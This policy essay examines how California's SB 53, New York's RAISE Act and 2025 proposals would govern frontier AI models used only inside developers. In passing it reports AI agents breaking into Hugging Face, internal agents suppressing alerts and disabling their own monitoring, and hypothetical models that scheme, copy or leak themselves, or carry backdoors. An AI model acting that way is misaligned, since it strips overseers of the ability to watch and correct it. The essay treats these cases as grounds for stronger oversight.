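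According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As of early December 2026, only California's duties are in force. The amendment brought New York's text close to California's, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the regular summaries on internal use among its additions.

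### How the laws apply before release

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California statute, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model, so the law can cover a company before anyone has used its model.

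"Deploy" is defined more narrowly as making a model available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, and a large company must include summaries of its risk assessments. A model that only staff use never triggers this report. Giving outside evaluators access to a model doesn't trigger it either, because the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or testing the model.

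SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. The company must also report critical safety incidents, and the state's form includes a question about whether internal use was involved.

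Under the statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The victims need not be Californians, and the risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, which covers the theft of stored weights and accidents during research.

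SB 53 doesn't list automated AI research as a catastrophic risk. A model that designs its own successor poses such a risk under the law only if the company can foresee that work causing one of the listed disasters. A company could conclude that its research model is safe because it doesn't help with weapons and stays within its permissions, and never have to tell the state that the model now does half of the company's research. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California still has to address.

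The revenue threshold also leaves out well-funded start-ups that spend billions on training but sell nothing. Only a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to publish a framework or send summaries. A start-up below the threshold would still have to report critical incidents, but it could use its best model internally for years without sending California any assessment. A company that has decided never to release its models is unusually likely to fall below the threshold, because it has less to sell.

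### Where California and New York differ

The Assembly's version of the amendment, as given in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions of a frontier model, deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It differs from California's law mostly in its deadlines, what the state learns about each company and who may raise concerns.

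| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or another schedule the state agrees to |
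| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for some staff | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's 72-hour deadline would have made a large difference in the Hugging Face case if the early warnings had been reportable. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before OpenAI's agents broke in, whereas California's deadline would have fallen during the intrusion. But a shorter deadline does not change what counts as an incident, and on-call staff who thought the test could continue are unlikely to have seen the alert as a sign of catastrophic risk.

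Under New York's registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. These contacts are useful when something goes wrong, but the statement doesn't have to mention any model. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

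New York's law also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It does not cover a model that stays in a Californian data centre and has only Californian users. Giving a team in Manhattan access would probably bring the model under the law, much as giving staff in Dublin access might bring one under the EU AI Act.

California protects employees better than New York does. A company may not punish staff for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that an agent has switched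 off its own monitoring would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York removed the whistleblower protection and outside audits that earlier drafts of its law had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York could improve its law without new legislation because the office that administers it may adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements. SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable general power.

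### The federal bill and custody

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The federal bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, with tests for scheming and loss of control. Internal use carries these risks as much as release does, but the bill's ban on deployment would not cover a model that stays in the developer's custody.

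Kwon and Casper point out that the duty to hand over material on request is broader than the ban, because it covers any company that develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A company training a system to automate its own research would arguably have to cooperate, but if it refused, the ban would affect it only when it wanted to release something.

The federal bill and the state laws have opposite weaknesses. California receives regular summaries without having to request them, but they contain little information about internal use. The Department of Energy could get almost everything, including the weights, but it would first have to know whom to ask. A law that combined the two approaches would use the summaries to identify models worth examining and the federal power to examine them.

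### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper's most specific criticism of the state laws is that neither defines "extensively", even though a company has to cover extensive internal use in its review process. The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, the model's permissions or how much the company relies on its output.

Only a small number of OpenAI staff used its research prototype for internal research. But a few people can keep many agents running day and night, so a model can do far more work than its number of users suggests. The company decides whether to measure use by the number of users or by the amount of work, and it has an obvious interest in choosing the measure that postpones the review.

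Kwon and Casper describe two ways to decide which internal use to regulate. Regulators could look at factors such as whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These factors are closely related to the actual danger, but officials would depend on the company to describe the system honestly. Alternatively, the law could require an assessment once a company has used a set total amount of computing power to run a model. This threshold is harder to evade and easier to check, but it would treat harmless spreadsheet tasks the same as attempts to improve a training method if they used the same amount of computing power.

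A separate problem is that the laws rely on a quarterly summary and an annual review of the framework, while an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily until March. In a version with details invented here, the model can read the company's code and suggest changes in January, and the company judges the risk to be low. Engineers then train it each night on the changes staff accepted that day. In the first week of February, the company lets it edit code directly. Two weeks later it can start small training runs, and by March it is assigning work to a dozen other agents.

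Each step looks small, so the company may decide that none of them needs a new assessment. By March the model has different abilities and much wider permissions than the one assessed in January. The company may also have several versions by then, because teams often adapt a copy for their own work, and each copy keeps changing separately.

The next quarterly summary may not correct this. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but it doesn't require a new assessment every quarter. If the company has committed to a new one in its framework, it has to carry it out, because breaking its own framework is a violation. If the framework leaves the timing to the company's judgment, the April summary could truthfully contain nothing new.

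The statute requires each framework to explain when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but those disclosures are the transparency reports that accompany release. Even if the company admitted that its March model was substantially different, this provision would not require it to publish anything while it used the model only internally. The problem is therefore somewhat worse than a company defining "major change" too narrowly.

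Kwon and Casper suggest tying new assessments to events, such as a model passing a test of dangerous abilities or gaining access to a more sensitive system. In the example, permission to start training runs would be a sensible trigger for a new assessment. Companies would then have an incentive to split changes into pieces too small to trigger one, so officials would also need records of the changes. Kwon and Casper propose logs that a company keeps continuously and an inspector can audit.

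The hardest gap to close is in what officials know. New York's register helps with the circular problem by identifying companies, and California officials can probably guess which companies their law covers, since few spend enough to train such models. But officials in neither state can see which unreleased models a company has or what those models do. The summaries include test data or incident logs only if the company chooses to add them, and neither law provides for anyone to check the summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where American regulators see trial protocols before testing begins.

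California can penalize a company for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. To use this rule, the attorney general would first need a reason to doubt the summary, most likely from an employee. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

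### California's first year

The Office of Emergency Services has an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. No count of the filings appears to be public. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about critical incidents. SB 53 requires no such report on the summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies send them or what they contain.

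The Hugging Face intrusion was the first serious test of the incident rule, and a state official said it did not meet the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The most specific public allegation under SB 53 concerns a release. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken the law with its Astra models because it had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune). Outsiders could make the allegation because they could compare OpenAI's promises with what it had published, which they could not do for a model that stays inside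 the company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has relied on powers other than SB 53. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI deceived the public and that its practices are a public nuisance, but mentions no claims under SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, which could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalties.

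The nuisance claim also does not depend on a model's release. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. If a court accepts that argument, long-standing, general nuisance law will reach further into a laboratory than the statute written for that purpose. But the case began after a widely publicized intrusion, and nuisance law gives the state no routine information about models that have not yet caused trouble. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

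According to Boone, Bonta notes in the complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer. If the agents were doing ordinary work, the law's exception for tests would not apply, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

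### Federal override

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception means that secret government work could hide some internal use from the state. The RAISE Act became law shortly after President Trump issued an executive order to limit state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and states have kept legislating. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law in October.

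Both statutes also let a state agency designate a federal rule or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own requirements, and companies can then follow that instead. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California might not, because the federal rule doesn't have to require any report to the state. Under both statutes, companies would still have to send internal-use summaries.

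Federal policy has so far favoured voluntary measures. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt President Trump's self-regulatory safety framework while federal and state investigations of their security practices intensified.

### Could other countries use this model?

A foreign government would have trouble getting the internal-use summaries from California. SB 53 allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments, and the permission does not mention the summaries. A separate provision limits access to the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know. The law therefore seems to keep them within the agency that receives them.

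New York's wording is broader. Its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a term the law does not define. A British or Japanese safety institute is a governmental entity in the ordinary sense, but a court might decide that the legislators meant only American agencies. The US Constitution also bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. New York might be able to share a particular summary informally, but a binding promise to share them all would probably need that consent.

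Information can pass more easily from other countries to California. SB 53 requires the state to let members of the public report critical incidents and does not restrict this to residents. A hospital in Lyon that traced an intrusion to a Californian laboratory could therefore alert the state. The agency may review such a report but doesn't have to, and the law doesn't require it to tell the hospital what it finds.

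It would be more practical for a country to pass its own version. Ziosi and her co-authors expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, and confidence in safety testing before deployment. A country such as Portugal, which has no frontier developer, could require both from companies that sell models there. It could also demand a copy of the internal-use summary that each large developer already has to write for California. Sending the copy would take the company little effort, and Portugal would regularly receive information about models that its citizens cannot use.

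Portugal would have to drop New York's territorial clause, because a law that copied it would miss every model that a company develops and uses only in the United States. Without the clause, Portugal would be regulating work in California, and its only real leverage would be over sales in Portugal. A company might give up that small market rather than describe its most valuable secret to another government. It would find it harder to refuse the EU or several countries acting together.

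Companies could also fairly object that sharing a summary with more recipients makes a leak more likely. California limits this risk by keeping the summaries in one office. A country asking for a copy would need to protect it similarly, and a small regulator might find protecting the summary harder than reading it.

Portugal would be no better than California at checking whether the summary was true. It could compare the summary with later incidents and with what the company told other governments, but this might not expose a lie the company told consistently. Reports from employees are a better check. SB 53 protects staff who report to California's attorney general or a federal authority, but does not mention foreign regulators. A country that hosts even a modest office of a frontier developer could protect employees who report to its own regulator, including about a model that runs on servers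 in another country.

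## Proposals of 2025 for governing internal deployment

A foreign regulator who obtained one of California's internal-use summaries would learn only what the company chose to include. Three proposals from 2025 are more specific about what a developer should do with an unreleased model and whom it should tell. Apollo Research proposes controls on who may use the model and for what. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worries most about theft and sabotage. A third group, with members at Chinese and American institutions, set out the minimum measures a company should take once AI does much of its research. All three proposals address companies and their home governments, so other countries would have to adapt them.

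### Apollo's five recommendations

Stix and colleagues first propose that companies extend their safety frameworks to detecting and controlling scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, in models that only staff use. A company has to limit and monitor what a model does after internal deployment as well as test it beforehand, because a scheming model has a reason to behave well during the test.

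The second recommendation is an internal usage policy that states which employees and AI systems may use a model, and for what purposes. If the policy didn't cover AI systems, employees could easily get around its limits. For example, if a company lets only twelve researchers give tasks to its new model, but an older agent that everyone uses can also pass tasks to it, then every employee can use the new model through that agent.

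Stix and colleagues propose two oversight bodies inside each company. A technical team would run the controls and monitor the model day to day, and a separate board would review the larger decisions about internal deployment. A team whose only job was to monitor internal agents might have connected the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion. It might also have misjudged the situation and let the test continue, as the on-call staff did.

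The fourth recommendation is to give selected outsiders, such as government agencies, critical information about internal systems, including what they can do and why the company thinks they are safe. The fifth is to prepare disaster plans with governments in case the company's own controls fail. Such a plan might specify who can order a data centre to shut down, and who warns other companies if a model has copied itself onto their servers.

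Stix and colleagues suggest that a government could trade for the information instead of requiring it by law. A company would voluntarily share what it knows about its internal systems in return for help obtaining energy and defending itself against attack. Developers want both kinds of help, so they have a reason to accept. But a company that already has enough electricity has less reason, and a government that has helped a company get electricity has a stake in its success. The government would also struggle to tell whether the company had shared everything it promised.

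Other countries could offer a similar trade. Norway, which has plenty of hydroelectric power, could connect a new data centre to the grid on condition that the owner reports on the models running there. Those reports would not cover a model that the same company runs in Texas.

### Rules that begin before sale

Stix and colleagues cite American rules on pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides to show that early oversight is not unusual. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it holds certain dangerous pathogens, and the FBI vets the people who will have access to them. A manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts producing a new chemical. A company generally needs a permit to test an unregistered pesticide outdoors on more than ten acres.

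These rules have different triggers, which for AI would roughly correspond to holding a model's weights, starting a training run, and giving an agent real work with wide permissions. The pesticide rule is the closest to internal deployment, because a field test can harm the surroundings even though the company is only trying the product out.

The comparison supports early oversight in principle better than it supports any particular rule. A listed pathogen has known dangers, whereas a developer may not know what a new model can do until people have used it for weeks. An inspector can also measure ten acres, but no one has an equally simple measure of how widely a company is using a model, especially one that changes every night.

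### Theft, sabotage and the American government

In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, their 2025 report for IAPS, Acharya and Delaney expect foreign states to want to steal or corrupt unreleased models. They think the industry's current security is probably too weak to prevent this. They also describe three things a model might do without an outside attacker: run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers, leak itself out of the company, or corrupt the development of its successors. Any capable agent with enough access could do the first two, but the third requires the company to use AI in its research.

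*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a shorter article by the same two writers in AI Frontiers, explains why internal models are a better target for theft than released ones. Stealing a model during internal use lets a thief catch up with the developer at once instead of being months behind by waiting for its release. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, the highest of which should withstand the most capable attackers. Google had described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second-lowest level.

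Sabotaging a model requires the same access as stealing it, but the model stays in place. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers built models that passed safety tests and misbehaved only under a particular condition. It also cites a 2023 study that changed a model's behaviour with as few as 100 corrupted training examples. If someone sabotaged a model that writes training data, the damage could spread to every later model, and the company might have deleted the original by the time anyone noticed.

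Companies already want to prevent theft, but according to the article, they still need the government's help. Strong security is expensive and slows research, so a careful company may lose ground to a careless one. Some of the work, such as fixing faults in widely used free software, helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it. Good security also takes years to build, so companies have to start before a serious theft occurs.

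Acharya and Delaney want the US government to expand its evaluations to learn more about internal systems, and to use intelligence to help defend them. They also want developers to borrow from the security practices of nuclear and biological research. The article goes further and says the government must require companies to be more open about their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models before release, could start testing earlier in development. The government could also stage mock attacks and perhaps require security clearances for key employees.

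The article describes how the months before release can serve as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get anything similar. This complicates the case against long internal use, because a rule that pushed companies to release sooner would shorten the buffer. But the buffer works only if the developer tells the defenders about the model, and a company using it purely for its own research has no need to.

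This is an American programme, and the likely thieves it describes are China and Russia. Most of the security measures would also make sense in London or Paris, and neighbouring countries would benefit too, because a stolen model could end up running somewhere with fewer safeguards. The clearances are harder to reconcile with international oversight, because a foreign inspector probably could not get one.

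### Minimum safeguards for AI that develops AI

In 2024, scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) addresses what that approval has to involve. A manager can approve a training run without understanding it if AI agents design it, write its code and check the results.

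The paper proposes four safeguards:

1. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI carries out those steps.
2. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs or doing weapons research.
3. They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises or grows because of automated research.
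4. They should prevent people and AI systems from stealing critical software, once AI could rapidly improve itself to the point of having catastrophic capabilities.

The safeguards start to apply when AI agents either automate a significant part of AI development or significantly speed it up. These can happen separately, since a company short of chips might replace most of its engineers with agents and progress no faster than before. Its staff would still understand less of the work, and an agent would have more chances to plant malware in the development software and use the company's servers for something harmful. Faster progress is dangerous because it gives the company and its government less time to react to each new capability.

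The authors' institutions include Fudan University in Shanghai and the American nonprofit Redwood Research. None of the authors was negotiating for a government, and researchers reach agreement much more easily than states do. But researchers from China and the United States, the main rivals in AI, endorsed the same four duties, which do not depend on the country a laboratory is in.

The two thresholds would need more work before they could go into a law, since the paper offers them as tools for communication, not as triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives a more exact threshold. Anthropic will consider its research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains a substantial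 part of the change.

Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so reaching the threshold would take roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year, not the 18-fold gain that comes from multiplying the annual gain by two.

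Only the company has the figures for this calculation, and even the company may be unsure of the result. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. If a treaty's duties began at such a threshold, the developer would in practice decide when they began.

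### What a company would have to disclose

The 2025 proposals call for information about internal systems but give little detail about which information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists questions in four categories.

The questions on **capabilities** cover how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, where it is much stronger, and how it scores on tests relevant to AI research. The company would also report these systems' share of the computing power it uses to run models internally. A growing share may mean the company is automating more of its research.

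On **usage**, the company would list the kinds of task it gives the models and say whether the models typically work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them. It would also report what proportion of changes to its training process human experts review, and how they review them.

The questions on **safety mitigations** cover what monitoring exists, whether the company has tried to get the model to fool its monitors, and how the model performs on tests for misaligned behaviour. Those on **governance** cover which uses the company prohibits, roughly how many employees have access, what behaviour would alarm the company, and how it would respond.

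The proportion of reviewed changes is perhaps the most useful item on the list. If a company reported 90 per cent in January and 40 per cent in April, an official who had seen none of the code would know that people were losing track of the research. The figure does not measure the quality of the review, since an engineer who glances at each change for ten seconds has technically reviewed it, so the list also includes the question about methods.

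If a company couldn't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise that question and three others. These cover the behaviour the company monitors for, the safeguards it has and how its internal models differ from its public ones. They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in the document that accompanies a release, because a company may use a model for research unrelated to its next product.

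The regular schedule would partly fix a weakness in California's law, under which a quarterly summary can be empty if the company has made no new assessment. The company would still decide what counts as a significant change. Charnock and colleagues mention that this choice could be narrowed by requiring a new report whenever something undermines the company's last safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, if a safety case from January relied on the model having no access to training runs, giving the model that access in February would require a new report.

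*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a later IAPS paper by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, offers companies a single standard for reports under the California, New York and EU rules. Each report would examine whether the AI or a malicious employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. For example, an AI agent has all three if it can hack, has shown a tendency to deceive and can reach the model weights unmonitored. Removing any one of the three should make harm much less likely, so officials can use the report to see where a safeguard is missing.

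### What companies have adopted

An earlier essay, *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, advised readers to assume that a company could not see all the ways its staff used its models unless the company specifically said otherwise. Three leading developers have since said more, and their policies now include parts of what the 2025 proposals recommended, though the proposals did not necessarily cause the changes.

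In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews, previously done before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for advanced machine-learning research. According to the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, research ability has its own thresholds because mismanaging such models could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general.

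Anthropic's policy is the most detailed about what the company must disclose to the public. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed.

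The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, not when staff start using it. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes this determination on 20 April, the analysis is due on 20 May, eleven weeks after use began. This still goes far beyond California's public disclosure rules, which require nothing specific to a model that stays inside the company.

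Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors, is similar to Apollo's proposed oversight board. The trust gets regular briefings on the Risk Reports and, according to Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of them since April 2026. But the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The trust has to approve a report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

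Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, every frontier developer should have an internal usage policy with controls that bind even the chief executive. This is the document's closest match to Apollo's usage policy, but it is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic's own plans include collecting logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, which comes close to the second of the four minimum safeguards.

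Stix and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 framework, which already covered significant agents that the company uses only internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has also described how it monitors its internal coding agents and how employees can raise concerns. The Hugging Face intrusion happened despite an early alert from OpenAI's monitoring, which is a reason for caution about what such policies achieve.

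Companies have done the most to assess internal models and publish some of the results, but they have given outsiders much less power over the decision to use a model. These policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### What an international version needs

To work across borders, each recommendation would also need a definition that countries share, someone to receive the information, protection for secrets, and a way to check the company's claims.

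| Recommendation | Definition to agree on | Who receives the information | What needs protection | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policies and controls on scheming | Which people and AI systems count as users | The public, for the policy itself | Details of the monitoring | Reports from staff, review of access logs |
| Regular disclosures | Which models to include, and what change requires a new report | The home regulator, then foreign ones | Research methods and plans for new models | Outside evaluators with access to the systems |
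| Warnings about catastrophic risks | How severe a risk must be, and when a company "knows" of it | The home government, then other governments | Anything that would help someone copy the capability | Tests by another country's institute |
| Security against theft | Which attackers the company must be able to stop | The home government's security agencies | Nearly everything about the defences | Mock attacks, with only the result shared |
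| Disaster plans | What counts as an emergency | A contact in each government | Intelligence and military methods | Joint exercises |

The proposals define internal deployment differently. Stix and colleagues at Apollo mean the use of a system that only the developer can access. The newer definition, from Charnock and colleagues, covers any model that does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, preparing training data or maintaining core systems, whether or not customers can use it too. If a company releases a model and its researchers keep using it to build the next one, only the newer definition still covers it. But that definition leaves out an unreleased model that only drafts contracts for the legal department, even though such a model would be just as attractive to thieves. A treaty could avoid both gaps by covering any unreleased frontier model in use as well as any model that does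 privileged tasks.

It is easy to find a recipient for information that can be public. Google has already described its safety framework in a report for the OECD, and the OECD could add questions on internal use to its common questionnaire. It is harder to find one for confidential information. Under the minimum-safeguards paper's proposal, warnings would go to the home government, as they do under the Seoul commitments, and everyone else would depend on that government to pass them on. If a laboratory in Shanghai told the Chinese government that its agents had produced a dangerous new capability, the US government might not hear of it, and vice versa. After the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed in 1986 to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A similar duty for AI would have to begin earlier, when a dangerous capability is discovered, so that other countries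 are warned before an accident happens.

A company can protect its trade secrets by signing a confidentiality agreement with a foreign regulator and letting officials read documents without taking copies. State secrets are harder to protect because the company can't waive its own government's rules. Anthropic may remove material from its public Risk Reports to comply with export controls or national security restrictions, and may withhold from outside reviewers anything the law forbids it to share. A British reviewer could therefore see less than an American one in a report on the same model, even if Anthropic wanted to show both everything, and only the US government can change that.

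Verification is the least developed part of all these proposals. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will find it hard to confirm a report if they cannot examine the models and surrounding systems. As an example of stronger outside oversight, they cite a 2026 assessment in which METR examined the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### What can spread by copying and what needs a treaty

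A measure can spread without a treaty if a company or country can adopt it alone and be no worse off. Safety frameworks have spread this way, starting as voluntary company policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a basis for later law in California, New York and the EU. Disclosure lists could spread similarly. A regulator in Brazil could add the ICML paper's questions to its own form now, and a company that had already answered them for one government could quickly answer them for another. Usage policies, better security and protection for employees who report problems could also spread this way.

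Governments can act quickly by copying each other's rules, but this spreads mistakes as well as good ideas. New York's law, like California's, refers to extensive internal use without defining it. Copying a rule also works only if companies have some reason to cooperate with the country that copies it, usually because they want to sell there.

A treaty becomes necessary when a country would lose by acting alone. The United States would be unlikely to warn China about a dangerous capability in an American laboratory, let foreign inspectors in, or accept any limit on the research itself unless China promised to do the same. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence they demand, so that developers do not end up competing under the weakest ones. Countries can move towards this by copying one another's rules, but a government that expects to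 gain from weak rules has no reason to copy strict ones.

Countries can begin to improve security at their AI developers without a treaty, since each has its own reasons to protect them. But Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible common safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights, which would make the required security cheaper. This is easier to imagine among allies than between the United States and China, neither of which would guard its weights less closely because the other had signed an agreement.

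### Self-policing, leaks and the cost to research

The team and board that Apollo proposes would be part of the company they oversee, and their members' careers would depend on its executives. Company frameworks have the same weakness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, judges the update an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if its trust asks for one. Otherwise, it needs one only if the report both covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leadership and trust decide whether those two conditions apply.

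Internal oversight is still worth having, because outside inspectors need logs to read and people to question. It also makes a false report harder to sustain. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice that the public version was misleading. Charnock and colleagues go further and argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can be used against them later. This seems too optimistic, because a false record doesn't harm a company until someone discovers that it is false, which they concede is hard.

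Disclosure requirements can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because it will have to report whatever it finds. Keeping the findings confidential helps a little. Requiring the assessment itself would help more, because a company could not then avoid reporting problems by never testing for them.

The risk of leaks is a serious objection, particularly to sharing information with many governments. Competitors could learn how a laboratory does its research, and thieves could learn where its defences are weak. A model might also learn how its monitors work if a description of them entered its training data. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that deeper access lets auditors give better assurance but also creates more security risk. The usual remedy is to publish a summary and show the details to a few trusted people. In an international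 system, this would mean telling many governments whether a company had passed a review but showing very few of them how its monitoring worked.

That remedy doesn't help when the recipient is the rival. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might speed up their own. Governments could react the same way. An American official who read that a Chinese laboratory had moved half its chips to automated research might well conclude that the United States should do the same. Rounded or delayed figures would reduce this risk but would also make the warning less useful.

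The burden on research is the objection that most affects how a rule should be designed. The main worry is that, if every trial counted as a deployment, a safety team might need approval to investigate the very behaviour the rule is meant to catch. Paperwork is a smaller concern. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate its expense, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

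The chemical and pesticide rules limit the regulatory burden by exempting small-scale work. American law does not require a manufacturer to give 90 days' notice for small quantities of a chemical made only for research, and a pesticide test on a few acres generally needs no permit. An AI rule could similarly exempt short, supervised trials in a sealed environment and apply once a model gets lasting permissions or works unsupervised for long periods. Maheshwari and colleagues would reduce the burden further by generally limiting reports to a company's most capable or riskiest internal model.

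A review at that point does not have to take long. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a small delay for a model that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. But that review missed the most worrying behaviour, and a more thorough one would take longer. Waiting periods of weeks or months would be a much heavier burden.

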